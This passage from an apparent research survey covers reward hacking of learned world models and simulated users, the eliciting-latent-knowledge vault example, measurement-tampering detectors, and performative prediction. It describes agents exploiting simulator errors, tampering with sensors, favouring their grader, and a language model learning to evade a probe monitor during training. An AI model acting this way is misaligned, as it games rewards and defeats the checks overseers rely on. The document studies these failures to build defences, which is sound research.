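PlayWorld's predicted success rates for 18 policies had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to WoVR, made a similar comparison with two policies on each of three tasks. Each policy ran 120 times in the world model and 120 times on a real robot, and the correlation was 0.97.

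These are good results for a simulator used to compare policies, but they don't rule out exploitation. If a simulator overestimated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, the correlation would still be perfect. The 18 policies in the PlayWorld comparison had also learned from demonstrations, so they hadn't been trained to exploit the world model's errors.

WoVR+ also provides evidence of where overestimates arise. Its longest task, packing a phone in a box, had four stages and took about 700 control steps. When the world model predicted the whole task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages. Its estimates were much closer to the real results when each prediction started from recorded images at the beginning of a stage.

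Even so, training in a world model usually improved real robots' performance. The table gives average success rates from three studies. One of them, *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reduces the reward for predictions that look unreliable.

| Test on real robots | Before | Earlier world-model method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR, Franka arm, three tasks | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
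| WoVR, AgileX arm, three tasks | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |
| HaWMPO, G1 robot, two tasks | 67.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| WoVR+, ARX-5 arms, six tasks | 39.2% | Not tested | 55.8% |

The earlier methods had weaker defences against hallucination but still helped on average. In these tests, exploitation seems to have reduced the benefit of training without making the robots worse than before. There is only weak evidence that HaWMPO's penalty helps, since HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and the earlier method in 29.

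### Simulated users who give away the answer

When an agent trains on conversations, the learned simulator is often a language model prompted to act as the user. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* that such simulators tend to accept wrong answers and reveal correct ones too early. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A real user would ask for a revision, but the simulated user may accept and praise the edit.

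The simulator can reveal the correct answer because its instructions include it. Since the agent's reward depends on how well its final answer matches the correct one, the agent can score highly by getting the simulator to reveal the answer and then repeating it. This wouldn't work with a real user who didn't know the answer.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how much a simulator's errors could matter over a conversation. Let $\delta_i$ measure how much the real and simulated users' responses differ at turn $i$, on average over the conversations that the agent would have with real users. If a conversation has $H$ turns and the reward for each turn is at most $R_{\max}$ in size, then the agent's total reward in simulation differs from its total reward with real users by at most

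$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

An early error counts more than a late one because it can affect every later turn. If $\delta_i$ is 0.02 at every turn and $R_{\max}$ is 1, the limit is 1.1 for a 10-turn conversation and 4.2 for a 20-turn one.

This limit applies to one fixed policy, and training may lead the policy into conversations where $\delta_i$ is much larger.

Their remedy is to train the simulator on real conversations so that it learns to ask for clarification, insist on its goal and reject poor answers. They then freeze it and train the agent against it. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained with simulators that were only given instructions.

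*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents exploited a simulated user even though their reward didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The agents handle requests that require changes to a database, such as a payment, while following a business's rules. The database rejects changes that break the rules, and a program checks whether its final state is correct. But the agents also have to talk to the simulated user, and during training their reward rose while their performance with other user simulators fell.

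An objective check therefore protects only the part of the task that it measures. The agent can't pass the database check through flattery, but it may learn to rely on one simulated user's habits that other users don't share. Training still helped overall, raising the success rate on τ²-Bench, a test of this kind of work, from 40.7% for Zeng and colleagues' starting model to 79.5% for their final one.

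A stronger language model may not be enough to make a simulator reliable. EnvSimBench, a benchmark for models that simulate environments, documents failures in seven frontier models.

### When exploitation did little harm

Some results are more encouraging. *Dream-MPC*, a paper on planning with a learned world model, found little difference between predicted and actual returns on one task. An October 2026 study of trained user simulators found that rewards from the simulators worked better than rewards from an external judge, which suggests that a learned simulator can provide useful rewards as well as practice.

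In experiments by Yin and colleagues, several policies learned movements that made no sense in reality but scored well in an inaccurate world model. The researchers were surprised that many of these policies still worked well on the real robot. They suggest that some exploits depended on situations that exist only in the model, so the policies never used those exploits on the robot.

With longer training, policies were more likely to rely on small errors in predicted depth or contact. When they did, their real success fell while their predicted success kept rising. Yin and colleagues recommend testing policies on the real robot during training and stopping when their performance there no longer improves.

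Zhou and colleagues measured how much performance was lost by training in a learned world model. They used RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator, as the true environment and trained the same starting policy in several world models. The table gives success rates from random starting positions.

| Where the policy trained | Adjusting a bottle | Pressing a bell |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.7% | 72.7% |
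| Ctrl-World, an earlier world model | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| WoVR, adapted to three cameras | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| WoVR+ | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| RoboTwin itself, until progress stopped | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The best learned model came within three to five percentage points of the true environment. The tasks were short and had clear results, the kind on which a learned simulator should do best.

### What the defences changed

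Most defences either improve the simulator or limit how far the agent can move into situations where the simulator is unreliable. The next table compares results with and without each defence. The figures are success rates, except in the last row, which gives the share of next steps the world model predicted correctly.

| Defence | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some rollouts start near critical moments | Two groups of LIBERO tasks | 79.7% | 82.5% |
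| Short rollouts, spread evenly over all stages | Packing a phone | 55% | 75% |
| World model retrained on the improved policy's behaviour | Two groups of LIBERO tasks | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Lower reward for suspicious predictions | Three groups of LIBERO tasks | 60.9% | 63.7% |
| Smoother exploration | Adjusting a bottle in RoboTwin | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| World model corrected from preferences | A 10-by-10 maze | 87.6% | 97.2% |

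The tests differ too much to rank the defences by these numbers, but they help show how each one works.

#### Shorter rollouts

A video model predicts new frames partly from frames it has already generated, so an early mistake can affect every later frame. WoVR starts some rollouts from recorded images just before the point where the original policy tends to fail, so the model has to predict only a few steps to reach that point.

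In the phone-packing task, WoVR+ starts separate rollouts at each of the four stages and rewards the policy for completing that stage. When Zhou and colleagues sampled each stage as often as full-length rollouts reached it, the policy got little training on the final stage and packed the phone in only 20% of trials. When they trained it equally on every stage, it succeeded in 75%.

Both versions used the same world model and rollout lengths, so short rollouts alone didn't produce the improvement. Short rollouts also cut the time for each update to 28 minutes, from 121 with full-length rollouts. With 20 trials per method, the difference between 55% and 75% is only four trials.

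The cost, as with short hindsight in RLHS, is that the reward misses any harm that appears after the rollout ends.

#### Retraining alongside the policy

Jiang and colleagues built a world model from 1,500 attempts by the original policy and trained a new policy inside it. Because a world model trained on an early policy's behaviour may be wrong about what a later policy does, they then refined the model with 1,000 attempts by the new policy and continued training.

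Extra data alone did not help as much. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the original policy raised success from 75.8% to 77.5%, whereas adding the attempts by the new policy raised it to 82.5%. Data from the new policy are more useful because they can reveal errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

The policy has to act outside the simulator to produce those data. This is acceptable when the exploit results in a missed grasp, but not when a single real attempt could do serious damage.

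#### Penalties for unreliable predictions

Another approach is to train several world models and compare their predictions. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two earlier methods based on uncertainty. MOPO reduces the predicted return where the models disagree, and MOReL ends a rollout when uncertainty becomes too high. Both discourage the agent from using the least reliable parts of the model, but also from finding good behaviour there.

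However, the models in the group can agree on a wrong prediction. If they all learned from successful demonstrations, they might all predict success for the same missed grasp.

HaWMPO uses a separate network to estimate how unreliable each predicted video clip is. If $R$ is the original reward and $H$ is the network's score from 0 to 1, the policy receives

$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)R,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network learned by comparing predicted clips with recordings of what really happened. On 50 clips that people had labelled, the chance that it gave a randomly chosen bad clip a higher score than a good one was 94%. A standard measure of image quality managed only 31%, which is worse than guessing. Clear pictures were therefore no evidence that the prediction was right.

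With $\alpha=0.3$, the penalty raised success on one group of LIBERO tasks from 69.2% to 77.2% and on another from 49.6% to 52.2%, but lowered it on a third from 64.0% to 61.6%. A stronger penalty of $\alpha=1$ raised success on the third group to 66.2%, so developers may need tests in the true environment to choose the penalty's strength.

Even a good detector might have a limited effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. HaWMPO reinforces a rollout if it does better than the average of its group. Suppose six of eight rollouts fail, one really succeeds with $H=0.1$, and one falsely appears to succeed with $H=0.6$. With $\alpha=0.3$, the true success gets a reward of 0.97 and the false one gets 0.82, while the group's average is 0.22, so training still reinforces the false success. The same happens even with $\alpha=1$, where the false success gets 0.40 and the average is 0.16.

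In the REALab experiments, an agent penalised by a tampering detector learned to produce errors that the detector missed.

#### Limits on exploration and varied simulators

Some defences restrict how a policy explores. The robot policies in WoVR+ choose a block of movements at once. Adding independent random noise to each movement makes the arm shake, which makes the world model's predictions worse. Zhou and colleagues instead added the same noise to every movement in a block, so the policy could still try different paths but moved smoothly. This may have helped partly by making learning more stable, so better predictions may not account for the whole gain in the table.

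PlayWorld limits changes to the policy more directly, by freezing the original robot policy and training only a small network. The policy generates its movements from an input that would otherwise be random, and the small network chooses that input. The agent can therefore learn to make better use of movements the policy can already produce, but it has less freedom to produce strange ones.

Randomness in the simulator can also help, as it did in the Doom experiment. Yin and colleagues found that varied predictions from PlayWorld made policies more robust, probably because the policies had to handle several plausible results of the same action. Training with several user simulators applies a similar idea to conversation. A trick that works on one simulated user would earn less reward if it failed on the others, but it would still be rewarded if they all shared the same weakness. At a minimum,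 testing with a simulator the agent hasn't trained on can expose the kind of overfitting that Zeng and colleagues found.

#### Correcting a world model from preferences

RENEW, a method from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, is designed to repair the world model without new demonstrations. A person is meant to compare two possible transitions and choose the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism because a person who is asked which path through a maze is better might choose the faster one, even if it goes through a wall.

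For transitions $A$ and $B$, to which the world model gives probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the method treats the chance that a person prefers $A$ as

$$\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}.$$

Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to walking through a wall and 40% to being stopped by it. The formula then gives a 40% chance that the person will find being stopped more realistic. If the person does, training raises the probability of being stopped relative to the probability of walking through.

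RENEW selects questions mainly about situations where several versions of the world model disagree. With 1,600 answers in the 10-by-10 maze, this raised accuracy to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for questions about situations chosen uniformly at random. In the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved the world model, while random questions made it worse.

A program that knew the true rules supplied all the answers, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people. A person can probably spot a robot walking through a wall, but would find it harder to judge whether a simulated customer is slightly more patient than a real one. The experiments also measured errors in the world model but didn't test whether an agent could still exploit it.

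### Agents that side with their grader

An agent can find a simulator's errors by trial and error, but it might also look for them if it has learned to care about what its grader wants. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

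This suggests that using a forecaster as the grader wouldn't by itself prevent the problem. An agent that has learned to seek high scores from its grader might do the same with a forecaster. If it also understood the forecaster's weaknesses, it could target rare errors that it would be unlikely to find by chance.

But the experiment doesn't show that forecasters are easier to exploit than other graders. It also doesn't show that an agent would discover a forecaster's errors without help, because the researchers told the models where the grader's wishes differed from other people's. Siding with the grader is harmless when the grader is right, as when the forecaster in the shopper example detects the lie.

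## When the forecaster foresees tampering but its forecast does not show it

An agent can also get a good forecast for a bad plan without the forecaster making any mistake. Many forecasters predict what sensors will record. If a plan would cause false readings, an accurate forecast shows them, and a judge who sees only the forecast will approve the plan. A more accurate forecaster would reduce model exploitation, which depends on wrong predictions, but it doesn't help here.

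The forecaster may still contain the information that the judge lacks. To predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, a model has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report such facts, a problem they call ELK. The knowledge is latent because the model uses it without stating it.

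### The vault and the diamond

Their example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and a large number of sensors and moving parts, which people don't know how to operate well. The system chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow.
2. A human judge rates the predicted footage. In practice, a model that has learned to imitate these ratings does most of the judging.
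3. A planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest rating, and the system carries it out.

People can understand a simple plan, such as closing a door when a robber approaches, but some plans are too complicated to understand, so people have to judge them by the predicted footage. The planner may find a plan that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture in front of the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts footage that appears to show a diamond, and the judge approves the plan.

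More cameras would make this harder, but the planner would search for plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues preferred to add a reporter, an extra output of the predictor's network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" If the reporter is honest, the judge can reject a plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering works.

### Two reporters with the same training score

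The obvious way to train the reporter is to use cases that people understand. A weak AI operates the vault, people label what happened, and training rewards the reporter for matching their labels. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone can tell. The designers hope a reporter that gets these cases right will also be honest about harder ones.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal description of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator instead infers what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

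| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A robber takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A robber takes it and covers the camera with an obvious fake picture | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A robber takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | No reliable label | Stolen | Safe |

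Both reporters match every label in the first three rows, so a score based on those labels can't separate them. Only the fourth row would, but the people who write the labels can't tell what happened in that case.

Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose one label in a hundred is wrong because the footage fooled the labeller. The human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches every label, while the direct translator matches only 99% of them. If the reporter is a human simulator, the system again rewards any plan that would fool a person.

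*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to prove a general version of this result. Its example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. The developers can check an answer about temperature against a measurement, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining. The paper proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept.

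The theorem is about certainty, so it doesn't show that a dishonest agent is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internal calculations as well as its answers.

### Three remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues rejected a remedy if they could describe any plausible case in which it would fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that a remedy is not guaranteed to work, but give little evidence of how often it would fail in practice.

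One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws in the camera that a person could find. A viewer may never think of that flaw, and a reporter that imitates the viewer would then get the label wrong. But a reporter could match every label by checking for all hundred flaws, while still reasoning only with human concepts. That reporter would miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

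AI assistants could teach people some of that physics. However, training a network to predict the world may take much less compute than training one that can explain what the predictor has learned. People would then still fall behind the predictor unless they could use far more compute.

Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of how people interpret footage, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. This can fail when the predictor is very large, because the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of a human viewer doesn't. If the predictor describes the world atom by atom, for example, the rules for recognising a person in a room could be more complicated than the model of the viewer.

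Designers could also penalise a reporter for relying on the late stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor computes the theft before the footage, so a direct translator can answer earlier than a human simulator, which has to wait for the footage. This penalty can fail if a careful robber first makes the camera permanently show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, although the robber may not yet have decided to take it. A reporter that says "safe" as soon as the diamond either is safe or will look safe can therefore answer before the direct translator.

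In 2021, Christiano put the chance that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) has a worst-case solution at about 50%. The problem was still open in 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that phrases facts differently from what people say, so that a user can ask about the fact itself. It acknowledges that this does not fully resolve ELK. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on several levels of oversight quality, then asks it to answer as though an ideal evaluator were checking. This works only if the model extrapolates correctly to an evaluator better than any it has trained with.

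### Asking why the diamond appears on camera

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach that doesn't need to translate the predictor's concepts. Researchers start with trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce that image. When a new plan also leads to footage of a diamond, they test whether the same explanation applies.

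Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames of video. In the trusted cases, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. After the swap, it stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the predictor should arrive at the same footage in a different way.

Checking why the diamond appears on camera is different from looking for unusual inputs. A new way of locking the vault may look nothing like the trusted cases and still keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason. An ordinary-looking plan may also make the diamond appear on camera for an abnormal reason, such as tampering.

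The approach needs a precise definition of "explanation", which the Alignment Research Center did not have, and a way to find explanations inside large networks, which the researchers thought might be impossible. They suggested practising on simpler problems, such as recognising when an input has triggered a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a cruder version. They trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when the name came from another group, such as Bob. They then trained detectors on the models' internal activity on easy questions with Alice-like names, and tested the detectors on hard questions with new names from both groups.

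The detectors were compared by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Both averages come from detectors that also had unlabelled examples from the test set. Detectors without them, which would have to catch an anomaly the first time it occurred, did slightly worse.

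Most of these detectors measured how statistically unusual the activity was without explaining it, so the results provide little evidence about whether explanations would work better.

Other evidence suggests that models can represent a correct answer they don't give. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a 2023 study of similar models in which simple classifiers, called probes, could often read the correct answer from the network's middle layers, regardless of the model's output. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses probes to track separately whether a model judges a solution to be correct, whether it expects a flawed reward to favour that solution, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. A reporter would likewise have to distinguish what is true from what will be rewarded.

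### The 2023 tampering benchmarks

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault problem into four tests for language models. Each test has a real outcome and several measurements of it. In a trusted set of easy cases, the measurements always match the outcome. In a harder, untrusted set, they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome is bad. A detector has to tell these fake successes from real ones without labels showing which are which.

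| Test | Real outcome | Measurements | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a diamond object in a list | The contents' shine, hardness and printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story makes its target profit | The bank's website, a call to the bank and transaction records | Three methods beat the baselines |
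| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of an edited version | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on true labels |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | The results of its tests | No method beat the baselines |

The most successful method was probing for evidence of tampering. It works as follows:

1. Train a language model to predict all the measurements.
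2. Collect untrusted cases in which the measurements disagree, for example because the shine is right for a diamond but the hardness is wrong. In these cases, someone has probably tampered with some measurements but not others.
3. Train a probe on the model's internal activity to distinguish these cases from the trusted ones.
4. Apply the probe to cases in which every measurement reports success, and treat those that resemble partial tampering as fake.

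Roger and colleagues think that detecting tampering may be easier than eliciting knowledge in general, for two reasons. An agent trying to fool several sensors may miss one and leave evidence, whereas a failed honest attempt usually just produces bad readings. Also, when an agent fakes success, the sensors agree for a different reason than they do in real successes, including the trusted cases.

The results fit the first reason fairly well. The methods did best on the diamond and story tests, where disagreement between measurements is strong evidence of tampering. In the function test, a program can pass some tests and fail others because of an ordinary bug. But Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the methods failed there because of their own weaknesses or because the test was unrealistic.

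### Newer scores

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran the probe for evidence of tampering on two of the tests.

| Test | AUROC reported in 2023 | AUROC in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| Generated stories | 0.86 | 0.961 |

The method was the same, so the higher scores don't show that detection has improved. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in how training started and in the order of the data explain the higher scores, and they warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. The models were also small, with about 350 million parameters in the diamond tests and a billion in the story tests.

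The paper's method, ACE, scored within 0.01 of the probe on the diamond test without using any measurements from the untrusted set. It trains two classifiers that both match the trusted labels but confidently disagree on some unlabelled cases. One should learn whether the measurements report success, and the other whether the outcome is really good. Since an agent in these tests never needs to tamper when the outcome is good, any disagreement points to a fake success.

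ACE addresses the problem of the two reporters by searching for two different rules that fit the same labels, rather than relying on training to find the direct translator. It could also work against an agent that never leaves failed attempts behind. However, the classifiers may end up differing on something irrelevant, and ACE did worse than the probe on the stories.

### What a working reporter would change

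A reliable reporter would let designers reward predicted facts instead of predicted sensor readings, which is the aim of belief-based reward. A judge of simulated outcomes could also use the reporter to check whether a good result was real.

The reporter could work before the agent acts. Roger and colleagues point out that their methods need only predicted measurements, so an overseer could reject a dangerous plan without trying it. This would protect against a single catastrophic action only if the predictions and the detector were both very reliable and didn't fail on the agent's worst plans.

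How reliable the detector has to be depends on how hard the honest task is. In an invented example, an honest plan keeps the diamond safe on 90% of nights, while a tampering plan shows a diamond on camera on 99% of nights. The agent earns 1 for each night on which the forecast shows a diamond and the reporter raises no alarm. If the reporter detects the tampering on a share $d$ of nights and never accuses the honest plan, tampering earns

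$$0.99(1-d).$$

This is less than 0.9 once $d$ is above about 0.09, so even a weak detector is enough. But if the best honest plan works on only 20% of nights, $d$ has to be above about 0.80. Detectors therefore need to be most reliable on the hardest tasks, where people are also least able to check the result.

Roger and colleagues expect a perfect tampering detector to work for concrete, short-term outcomes that people can measure, such as whether a power plant is generating electricity or secretly buying it. It would be much less useful for research whose value people can't recognise until the project is finished.

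### Training an agent against the detector

An AUROC of 0.985 means that the detector ranks a randomly chosen real success and a randomly chosen fake one in the wrong order 1.5% of the time. But an agent trained against it can learn to produce the kind of fakes the detector misses, rather than a random sample. The 2023 benchmarks used fixed examples, so they did not test this.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, did test it for reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on coding problems that it could pass by replacing the function that tests its answers. They penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged a suspected hack. One monitor was a probe of the model's internal activity, and another was a much larger language model that read its answers. With either monitor, the model learned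 to hack in most of the ten training runs.

The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked during training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by taking the correct verdicts and flipping some at random. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. Random mistakes follow no pattern, so the model can't learn to cause them. With the 90% accurate simulated monitor, the researchers estimated an average reward of 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem.

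The model evaded the probe in two stages. At first, it gave answers that the probe already misclassified. Later, after hacking had become common, its internal activity changed so that the probe no longer detected the hacking. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this change.

A probe trained on examples of this hack worked much better. The researchers took the examples from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model didn't learn to hack or change its internal activity to avoid detection. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the internal activity shifted about as much as it had with the original probe. A detector can therefore become less reliable even while the rate of hacking stays low.

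Strong or frequent penalties could suppress hacking, but they made evasion more likely because the reward then depended mostly on the monitor. Including easier problems reduced hacking, probably because honest answers succeeded more often. When Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to medical advice and short biographies, some designs held the rate of hacking at the level seen before training.

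Forecast-based reward could have an advantage here. In these experiments, the probe read the same network that the penalty was training. A vault's reporter would read the predictor, which could be a separate network trained only to predict accurately. The agent's reward would then not train the predictor to hide what it represents. The agent could still search for plans that the reporter already misjudges, so the separation would prevent only the second stage of evasion. The advantage would disappear if one language model both chose the actions and predicted their results, as in one of the arrangements Roger and colleagues suggest.

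Successful training can also leave a detector with too few examples to learn from. Roger and colleagues' best probe learns from cases of partial tampering, but they expect an agent that avoids suspicion to produce very few of these. They suggest having people stage such cases, or training a version of the agent to tamper in an environment where it can do little harm.

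## Forecasts that change the outcomes they predict

An agent rewarded on forecasts changes its behaviour in response to them, so the forecasts help determine what happens. Suppose a forecaster estimates each plan's chance of success, and the agent learns to put more effort into plans with high estimates. A plan with a low estimate may then fail for lack of effort. A forecaster trained for accuracy may score better by influencing events than by predicting them honestly, even when the agent doesn't try to fool it.

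*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, uses the term "performative prediction" for cases in which making a prediction can change reality. The change can make the prediction more or less accurate. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives an example of each. Users click on what a recommender ranks highly, which makes its predictions come true, while drivers jam the route that a traffic forecast recommends. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued as early as 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a prediction can make it wrong.

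### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. This means that $S(q,q)\ge S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, where $S(p,q)$ is the expected score for reporting $p$ when the true probability is $q$. The rule is strictly proper if only the honest report achieves the best score.

Squared error, where lower is better, gives a strictly proper rule. The expected error is

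$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for misreporting. The term $q(1-q)$ is the error that even a perfect forecaster can't avoid, because the event is uncertain. This error is largest when $q$ is 0.5 and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. A forecaster with no influence over $q$ can reduce only the penalty for misreporting, so it does best by reporting $q$.

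### When the best report is false

Now suppose that the report affects the event, and that a report of $p$ makes its probability

$$q=0.2+0.5p.$$

A report of 0.4 is a fixed point because it produces a probability of 0.4. Substituting this $q$ into the formula for expected error gives $0.2+0.1p$, which the forecaster minimizes by reporting 0.

| Report | True probability | Cost of misreporting | Unavoidable error | Total expected error |
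|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Compared with the honest report, a report of 0 loses the forecaster 0.04 for being wrong but gains it 0.08 by making the event easier to predict. If the event is a plan's success, the false report halves the plan's chance of succeeding. The forecaster has this incentive even without a goal of making the plan fail, because the score rewards anything that makes the result more certain.

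### How far the best report can be from the truth

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that changing to another strictly proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. For every such rule, there are cases where the only fixed point scores worse than some other report. If the influence of reports on events varies smoothly and randomly enough, a highest-scoring report that gives every outcome some chance is almost never a fixed point.

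They also derived limits on the error. For two outcomes, let $f(p)$ be the probability that results from reporting $p$, and let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an honest report when the probability is $p$. At any best report strictly between 0 and 1,

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

Here $f'$ is the strength of the report's influence, $G'$ is what the forecaster gains by shifting the probability, and $G''$ is how heavily the rule penalises small misreports. With squared error, the gap between the report and the truth is at most half the largest slope of $f$. In the example the slope is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25, and the report that scores best is off by 0.2.

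A rule with a large $G''$ relative to $G'$ makes the gap smaller. If $G(p)=e^{kp}$, the ratio $G'/G''$ is $1/k$. With $k=50$, the best report in the example is 0.42, which makes the true probability 0.41. A designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can make the gap as small as they like by increasing $k$.

However, the penalties for misreporting become extremely uneven. With $k=50$, the same small misreport lowers the expected score about 72 billion times as much when the true probability is 3/4 as when it is 1/4. A model trained on this score might learn almost nothing about the lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that limits error this tightly has this kind of imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

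With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every pattern of influence of a given strength. Probability can move in only one direction when there are two outcomes, but with three, a misreport about one outcome can shift probability between the other two. The rule would therefore have to penalise misreports in every direction much more than it rewards influence in any direction, and no convex $G$ can do that everywhere. For weak influence, the smallest error a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the influence.

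In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and squared error, the average distance between the best report and the truth was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The simulations calculated the best reports directly, so they don't show whether a trained forecaster would find those reports.

### Fitting the forecast to its own effects

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing how the forecaster learns instead. In each round, the forecaster treats the probability produced by its last report as fixed and reports that probability next. In the example, a first report of 0 leads to reports of 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, halving the distance to 0.4 each time. They prove that repeated gradient descent can also reach a fixed point, and that a prediction market ends up close to one if each trader has little influence.

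Simple retraining settles in this way only if the model's influence is weak enough. Hardt proved that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle even when a model strongly reinforces its own predictions, as long as part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. But the prediction it settles on may be wrong. Suppose a video's watch time is 0.2 hours plus 1.5 times the predicted watch time. Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty weight of 1, they settle at 0.4 hours, while the true watch time is 0.8. In Hardt's mathematical model, a designer can calculate the strength of the influence from two rounds of retraining and correct for it.

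A self-consistent forecast can also be harmful. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, people read a forecast of the probability of a bank run and then decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct. Retraining the forecaster moves its forecast to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so scoring forecasts on accuracy doesn't favor the one that makes a run less likely.

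### Whether training finds the incentive

A forecaster may not learn to influence events even if it would benefit from doing so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a model that predicted two random numbers, both 0 on average. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them was a mistake, but it made the other easier to predict at the next step.

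Models trained with ordinary gradient descent did not use their predictions to make later ones easier, but models trained with population-based training often did. This method trains several models at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Each model still learned only from its present error, but selection favoured models whose earlier predictions had made their later ones easier.

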